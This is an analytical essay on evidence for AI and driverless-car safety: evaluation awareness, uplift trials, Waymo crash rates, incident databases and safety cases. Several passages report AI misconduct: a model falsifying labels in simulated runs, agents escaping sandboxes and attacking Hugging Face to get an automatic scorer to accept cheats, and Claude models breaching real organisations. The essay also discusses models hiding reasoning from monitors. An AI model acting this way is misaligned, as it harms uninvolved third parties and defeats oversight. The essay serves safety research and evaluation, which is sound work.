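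Nobody knows r. The published rates count only cases in which a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it answers, mentions being tested. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to correct for awareness by excluding every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer on all tasks. This suggests that awareness does not explain the improvement, provided that the models usually mention it when they notice they are being tested.

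That condition has become harder to rely on. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. On medium-length chains of thought, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent. OpenAI found no evidence that the newest of these could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. But the model may need little reasoning to notice that a task looks artificial, so it could do this without writing anything down.

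In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 simulated research runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do. Taken alone, the second result puts the rate in such runs below 0.015 per cent. Apollo nevertheless judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. This seems right, since a bound from tests the model recognises does not extend to its behaviour in use.

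Awareness of being tested can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes a network is fake may attack it expecting no one to be hurt. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its supply-chain results. If GPT-6 Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2 per cent figure would overstate the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their instructions.

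In one evaluation, AISI ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent unexpectedly took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The sample provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it shows that such behaviour can occur outside simulations.

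### A trial with 153 novices

To find out whether a model helps people do harm, researchers have to test people as well as the model. In a *randomised controlled trial*, they assign participants to groups by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in the help they receive. In one such trial, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2 per cent completed the series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

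Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could easily have produced the difference. A standard approximation puts the ratio of the two success rates between about 0.2 and 2.8, so the main result is compatible with models seriously hindering novices or nearly tripling their chances of success.

Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling results from the separate tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a tenfold effect very unlikely for these novices, tasks and models, but a doubling is still possible. The models may also not have helped at all, since the interval includes 1.

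Even a modest effect could matter if a harmful project required several steps. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three steps, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. The trial had too few complete successes to test this.

An average over ordinary novices can also hide a large effect on a few people. If only one novice in 1,000 could use a model to do something dangerous, a group of 77 would have about a 7 per cent chance of including such a person. A guarantee against misuse has to cover that person, who is more likely than the others to try again after a failure.

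The participants used models from mid-2025. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable on biology benchmarks, though not distinctly more so than earlier models. But benchmark scores do not measure how much a novice would achieve in a laboratory with that model. A new trial takes months to organise, run and analyse, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

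## Accident and incident records

A record of real use includes situations that testers did not think of. Driverless cars have the best-documented record of any AI system. In the United States, their operators must report crashes to the federal government, and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive, so anyone can calculate its crash rate.

### 275 million miles

In the United States, crashes involving human drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do no worse. By the 3/n rule, the answer is

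*3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles*

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that a fleet of 100 self-driving cars would have to drive day and night for more than 12 years without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations of safety would take hundreds of billions of miles and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

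A large fleet in paid service can cover the distance much faster. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reports that they now drive more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace they would have passed 275 million in early July. That distance can prove something about deaths only if there were none. The evidence also arrives late, because the people the guarantee is meant to protect must share the road with the cars while the miles add up.

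### Waymo's crash record

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they give a usable estimate sooner. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The last two columns below are derived from the reductions it reports.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
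|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.23 | 3 | 50 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 66 | 371 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 156 | 863 |

The rate of serious crashes is 94 per cent lower than the human rate, and the other two rates are 82 per cent lower. The first figure is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and independent events, a count of three is consistent with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 50 crashes expected at the human rate, that is a reduction of 82 to 99 per cent. For crashes with any injury, the same calculation gives 79 to 85 per cent. Both ranges ignore the uncertainty in the human rate.

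Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which its dashboard shows as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

The comparison depends on which human drivers Waymo chooses. Waymo uses police crash records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a government estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73 per cent lower.

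A more serious objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads, and that nobody publishes comparable crash and mileage data for attentive drivers or taxi drivers. That is a good answer for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, but less helpful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and none of the cities gets much snow.

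Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that a federal order requires it to report every crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag. However, the company counts an injury as serious only after it obtains the police report, and lists the crash as "unknown" until then. Serious crashes are so few that a handful of late reports could change the figure noticeably.

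Independent researchers have confirmed the direction of the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, though the difference varied by city, from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower overall.

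Together, these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places where they have driven. But people were still hurt in about 156 crashes, nearly half of them rear-end collisions, so the figures do not support a claim that the cars cannot harm anyone. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the total includes any in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not rule out such crashes.

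The record supports an average over a particular mix of streets, weather and other drivers, not a worst-case bound. It would be weaker evidence about new software or a new city. The crash figures would also omit a car that blocked an ambulance without touching it.

### Coding 9,001 incidents

Most AI systems have no comparable record. Instead, volunteers, researchers and international organisations collect news reports of harm in public databases. The AI Incident Database uses the term "incident" because "accident" would have excluded intended harm.

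*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three of these databases and identifies 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It examines whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. This check was possible only for the 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the harm.

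Their codebook separates misuse from harm within a system's intended purpose. A coder first records how the provider presents the system's purpose, then checks whether the use that led to the harm fits it. Harm from errors, bias or bad design counts as within the purpose if people were using the system as intended. A system that worked perfectly counts as misused if somebody used it for another purpose, and the coder records whether this was the organisation running it, a user or an outsider. If the reports do not show how people used the system, the coder marks the case as unclear.

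This distinction is similar to the one between intended and unintended harm, but not identical. When a missile kills its target, the harm is intended, but the missile is being used for the purpose it was sold for. Someone who uses a story-writing program to calculate a drug dose is misusing it, but may not intend any harm.

The paper does not report how many incidents fall on each side of this line. Its nearest figure is for "malicious actors and misuse", a category of risk that covers people who deliberately use AI for fraud, propaganda, attacks and similar purposes. This category accounts for 43 per cent of the larger sample of 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of the smaller sample of 1,901, mainly because the reports often name no company. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in the category, they identify no organisation that provided or ran the system, as when an unknown fraudster uses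 an unknown program to imitate somebody's voice. Failures of the AI system itself rise from 13 per cent of the larger sample to 30 per cent of the smaller one. Misuse would therefore look like a minor problem to anyone who saw only the smaller sample, though the larger one suggests that it is a major one.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51 per cent of incidents as intentionally caused. It attributed 35 per cent of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57 per cent of incidents from 2025. The higher share in 2025 might mean that misuse has grown, or that journalists have become more interested in deepfakes.

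Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the coding for Allmendinger and colleagues. The researchers measured how well coders agreed with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what guessing would produce. If they agree on 90 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by guessing, kappa is 0.8. Opus and a human coder reached 0.92 across the labels on 100 incidents. Opus and Sonnet reached 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but as low as 0.66 on which organisation had run the system. These are good results, though the paper gives no separate kappa for the label that distinguishes misuse from intended use. The two models also come from the same developer, so they might make the same mistakes. Even perfect agreement would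 show only that the coders read the reports in the same way, and the reports may be wrong because the databases include allegations as well as established facts.

### Why the databases give no rates

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

*recorded incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded*

A guarantee concerns how much harm a system does per use, but the number of incidents in a database also depends on how often people use the system and what share of the harm is reported. Suppose a database has 100 incidents involving one chatbot and 200 involving another. If people used the second chatbot ten times as often, and journalists were equally likely to report harm from either, the second did a fifth as much harm per use. If journalists were instead four times as likely to report harm from the first, the second did four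 fifths as much. Databases contain neither the number of uses nor the share of harm that they miss, so these calculations are impossible for real chatbots.

Even the federal records for driverless cars don't include how far the cars drove. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but neither company published its mileage, so the counts don't show which company's cars were safer.

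The share of incidents that gets recorded probably varies a great deal. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the databases depend on media coverage, which overrepresents large companies in the English-speaking world. A chatbot that tells a student to die makes the news, but one that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice may not. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own filings, and half of the 1,901 involved a type of risk that the company responsible had not disclosed before or after the event.

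The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm, just as aviation authorities include near misses. Allmendinger and colleagues include only harm that occurred, and count one continuous episode as one incident, however many people it affects.

One well-documented case in an incident database is enough to disprove a guarantee, and it may reveal an assumption that engineers did not know they were making.

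### Agents outside their limits

Isolation failed in two ways in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the agents were supposed to stay inside isolated environments, or sandboxes. The agents got out, and about 1,200 of them communicated between separate sandboxes through an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

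*Authorised scope* also failed. OpenAI had permitted the agents to attack only the test's targets, but no mechanism enforced that limit once they could reach other systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents broke into several systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing. Hugging Face was a victim, and so was OpenAI, because the agents exposed some of its internal data to the public internet.

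Any safety argument that assumed the agents were isolated stopped applying when they got out. This kind of error is worse in a test of hacking skills than in most other tests, because the tasks reward the same abilities an agent needs to break out.

In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The testers had assumed that the models could not reach real targets. Here too, the people harmed had not taken part in the test or agreed to it.

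### Was the harm intended?

OpenAI did not intend the attack and apparently did not expect it, so from the company's point of view the harm was accidental. A court might still ask whether the company was negligent, since it had given capable agents hacking tasks and failed to notice for weeks that they had left their sandboxes.

The agents' motive is harder to assess. Early accounts, such as one in The Decoder, suggested that they were seeking the solutions to the test, but METR's investigation pointed to a different motive. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), which summarises the investigation, some of the test problems were impossible, and the agents had found ways to cheat. They then tried to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheats, and attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into how to do that.

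If METR is right, the agents broke in to get a better score. They would have had no reason to attack if they had been certain to learn everything they wanted about the scorer without breaking in, so by the counterfactual definitions of intention they intended to gain access. But they gained nothing from the cost and disruption to Hugging Face, and would presumably have attacked even if that harm had been certain to happen anyway. By the same definitions, the harm was a side effect, like the passengers' deaths in the example of the bomb on the aircraft.

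It is less clear whether the agents foresaw the side effect. At least one agent declined to take part and called another's behaviour malicious, so some of them had enough information to recognise the harm. Others may not have considered it. If it makes sense to ascribe intentions to the agents at all, the break-in was most plausibly intended, and the damage was foreseen by some agents and accidental for the rest.

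Whether Anthropic's models intended harm depends on what they believed. If a model mistook a real company's network for part of the exercise, it would have intended to break into a simulated target, and the harm to the real company would have been accidental.

A specification that prohibited only actions intended to cause harm might therefore have permitted all these attacks. A specification that prohibited access to any system outside a fixed list would have excluded them regardless of what the agents wanted or believed, and a verifier could check compliance without determining their motives. This is a strong practical reason to prefer limits on actions to limits on intentions.

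METR's account of the motive is also less certain than a crash report. OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of the agents' activity and allowed the investigators into its offices for only a few days. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records. According to Mother Jones, they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

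Investigators could learn more by changing the situation and watching what the agents do, as Ward and colleagues propose. For example, they could give the agents full information about the scorer and see whether the agents still attack other systems. They would need permission to run the same models in similar conditions, which no law currently guarantees. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to have this access, along with complete transcripts and interviews with staff. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, said he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such events only if they choose to.

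## Combining proofs, design and tests in a safety case

No proof, design limit, test or accident record covers everything that can go wrong with a system, so engineers combine them in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including healthcare, have since adopted it.

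A safety case consists of a claim, evidence such as a proof or a set of test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A claim about a whole system is usually too broad for one piece of evidence, so the developer splits it into narrower claims until each has its own evidence. Somebody also has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Older industries often set a numerical limit. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the designers of an American nuclear reactor must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

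### A dosing assistant

Suppose a hospital adds a language model to a pain-relief pump. The model reads a patient's notes and requests a delivery rate, a nurse approves it, and a small program called the limiter stops the pump from delivering more than 3.05 milligrams in any hour. The hospital wants to claim that fewer than one treatment in 500 will lead to an accidental overdose. To support this, it needs a separate claim about each of three risks: the pump might exceed the limit, the model might get round the limiter, or a rate within the limit might be too high for a frail patient.

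| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter never lets the pump deliver more than 3.05 mg in an hour | Machine-checked proof about the limiter's code | The vial has the right strength and the motor obeys the code |
| The model can reach the motor only through the limiter | Design: the model's computer has one outgoing wire, which carries only a requested rate | Nobody has added another connection |
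| The model rarely requests a rate that is dangerous for the patient | Tests: pharmacists found no dangerous request in 3,000 cases | The cases resemble the ward's patients, and pharmacists recognise a dangerous rate |

The probability of an overdose is at most the sum of the probabilities of these three failures, even if the failures are not independent. If the model makes one request per treatment, the 3/n rule puts the rate of dangerous requests below one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The proof and the design might reduce the other two probabilities to almost nothing, but the case would still only support a bound of about one in 1,000. More test cases would improve this bound, but a stronger proof would not. The bound is enough for the hospital's claim if the assumptions hold.

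The argument also assumes that an overdose cannot happen any other way. A patient who secretly takes her own sleeping tablets might stop breathing even when the drug is given at a rate that any pharmacist would approve.

### A separate branch for misuse

None of the three claims covers a nurse who wants to kill a patient. The proof assumes that the vial has the right strength, and a murderer could load a stronger one. The hospital can estimate how often this happens by mistake. If nurses load the wrong vial in one treatment in 1,000, and a colleague's check catches 99 per cent of these mistakes, one treatment in 100,000 goes ahead with the wrong vial. But a murderer would wait for a night when the colleague signs without looking, so these figures don't apply to her.

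The misuse branch therefore needs a worst-case claim, such as "no member of staff acting alone can make the pump deliver an overdose". The hospital could support it with a pump that accepts only sealed, coded vials and requires two people's badges to change a prescription. It could also hire testers who know the full design to play the murderer. The claim does not cover two nurses who conspire or one who injects the drug by hand, and the safety case should list both exclusions.

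If a nurse could ask the model which dose would make a death look natural, the model might help with an injection by hand. The limiter would not prevent this, but the hospital could restrict the model's output to a number. The safety case needs a separate claim about theft, because a patient suffers pain if a nurse steals some of the drug, even when every claim about overdoses is true.

### Doubt about the assumptions

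A proof bounds the risk only while its assumptions hold. If b is the proved bound, then

*P(harm) ≤ b + P(an assumption fails)*

This is because harm either happens while all the assumptions hold, with probability at most b, or happens when one has failed, which cannot be more likely than the failure itself. Suppose a proof based on a model of the patient's body gives a bound of one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. The proof then supports a bound of only about 1 per cent, ten million times higher, and the hospital can no longer claim one in 500. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

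A doubt of 1 per cent is reasonable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) estimates from hospital studies that staff make dose errors in 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations. It also cites an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals.

An argument can fail because its theory, model or calculations are wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

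The sum above makes the pessimistic assumption that harm is certain once an assumption fails. Ord and colleagues use the exact formula:

*P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)*

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. A developer may use the exact formula to justify a lower figure than the sum gives, but needs evidence from outside the original proof about what happens when the argument fails.

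One objection is that a flaw might mean the risk is lower than the report estimates. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any other value is higher than the report's estimate of one in a billion. They accept that their own argument might be wrong, but even with a 90 per cent chance that people should take the report at face value, the risk would be about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

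The sum matters most for extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a disaster. If the argument for that figure had even a one in a million chance of containing a mistake, it would support a bound of only one in a million.

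### Reducing the doubt

Monitoring can expose a false assumption before anyone is hurt. Suppose staff measure the drug in patients' blood, and a wrong model would make a visibly wrong prediction for one patient in 100. If the predictions are right for 500 patients in a row, the probability that the model is wrong falls from 1 per cent to about 0.007 per cent by Bayes' rule. This works only for errors that affect the measurements.

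A monitor can also prevent harm after an assumption has failed. If a breathing sensor stops the pump in time in 99 per cent of such cases, a 1 per cent doubt about the assumption adds 0.01 per cent to the bound. The sensor must not depend on the same assumption, and it must act fast enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. An AI agent could keep running for an hour, which may be long enough to break into another company's systems. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation it covers.

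Independent review can find mistakes in the argument. If a reviewer would notice 80 per cent of serious flaws, a clean review lowers a 1 per cent chance that the argument is seriously flawed to about 0.2 per cent. But a second reviewer with the same training may miss the same flaws. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States ran for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report. The experts who wrote it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, and overlooked that nobody would be left to observe the result if the Earth had been destroyed.

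Ord and colleagues therefore recommend adding a separate argument for the same conclusion. Physicists did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black hole would evaporate, and that if one didn't, it would be unlikely to lose its electric charge. If it did lose its charge, the survival of dense stars showed that it would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. Each later argument applies if the earlier ones are wrong. As with the pump's lockout and flow sensor, multiplying the probabilities of failure is valid only if the arguments are independent, so they must not share a premise.

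### When the evidence conflicts

A proof may still be valid after the system has caused harm. Suppose the hospital has claimed that the risk of an overdose is one in a million per treatment if its assumptions are true and one in 1,000 if they are false, and it sees a 1 per cent chance that they are false. Doctors then confirm exactly one overdose in the first 1,000 treatments. The chance of this was about one in 1,000 if the assumptions were true and about 37 per cent if they were false, so the probability that they are false rises to about 79 per cent. The hospital should withdraw its claim and stop using the pump until it finds the cause. The proof is still useful because investigators can focus on the vials, the motor and the dose limit instead of the limiter's code, just as the bugs in verified systems lay outside the proofs.

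Near misses can also contradict a safety case. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Earlier flights had landed safely even though their seals had suffered damage that the design did not allow for. Feynman regarded the damage as a warning and did not think the safe landings guaranteed that the next flight would be safe.

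In other cases, tests pass but worst-case analysis fails. Suppose the dosing model passes all 3,000 tests, but an analyst finds a rare abbreviation that makes it read a weekly dose as a daily one. If the abbreviation can appear in a patient's notes only by chance, the hospital can weigh the fault by how often that happens. If somebody who wants to harm the patient can edit the notes, the hospital should judge the fault by its worst case, and has to fix it or block the input. If a verifier runs out of time without finding a dangerous input, that is not evidence of danger, but the hospital may claim only the average failure rate that its tests support.

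A design can also seem secure and still fail in use. After its agents escaped from their sandboxes in July 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now cuts its training clusters off from the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out. This is the right response, because the escape disproved the claim that the agents were isolated, and fixing one hole would not have been enough to justify that claim again.

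### What developers and laws require

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

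Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's safety-case procedure for training runs. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all the affected runs. This rule is especially valuable because it makes permission to continue depend on whether the assumptions behind the case still hold.

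Other developers also aim for acceptable risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a commitment in Anthropic's 2025 policy to make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which assess risk and do not claim to rule out harm.

The law has similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, which would probably include the dosing assistant, to reduce the remaining risk to a level it judges acceptable. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets these requirements,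 describes processes for assessing and mitigating risk. Neither law requires proof that a system cannot cause harm.

A safety case may also cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also works to prevent lesser harms, but a safety case that covers only severe harm could still be correct if the system had killed 100 patients.

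It is not settled who should judge safety cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross a set level of capability. Their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have.

### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may look for evidence that supports each claim and stop when they have enough. Ord and colleagues call this *expectation bias*, the tendency to reach the desired answer rather than the correct one. They expect it among a project's opponents as well as its advocates. A proof checker rejects invalid steps, so in the part of the case that rests on proof, the bias mainly affects the choice of specification and assumptions.

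Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before the company's agents escaped. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. A safety case written under such pressure might list isolation as an assumption that nobody had checked.

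Defenders of safety cases can reply that writing an assumption down at least lets critics challenge it. Ord and colleagues suggest assigning that criticism to a "red" team, which tries to demonstrate a risk while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose. Blind tests can also help, because wanting a particular answer doesn't help researchers pass them. Wasil and colleagues imagine giving researchers 100 models, an unknown number of which obey instructions only when they infer that somebody is watching closely. The researchers have to identify these models from their internal workings, using only inputs on which all 100 behave alike.

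An internal critic's dissent report is also of little use if she fears for her job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

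Outside assessors have less to lose than the developer from finding flaws in a safety case. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to complement its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. But *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal weakens its conclusions.

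Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any attempt would show in their reasoning. The claim about reasoning matters most, because if a model can subvert its developers without leaving signs in its reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence.
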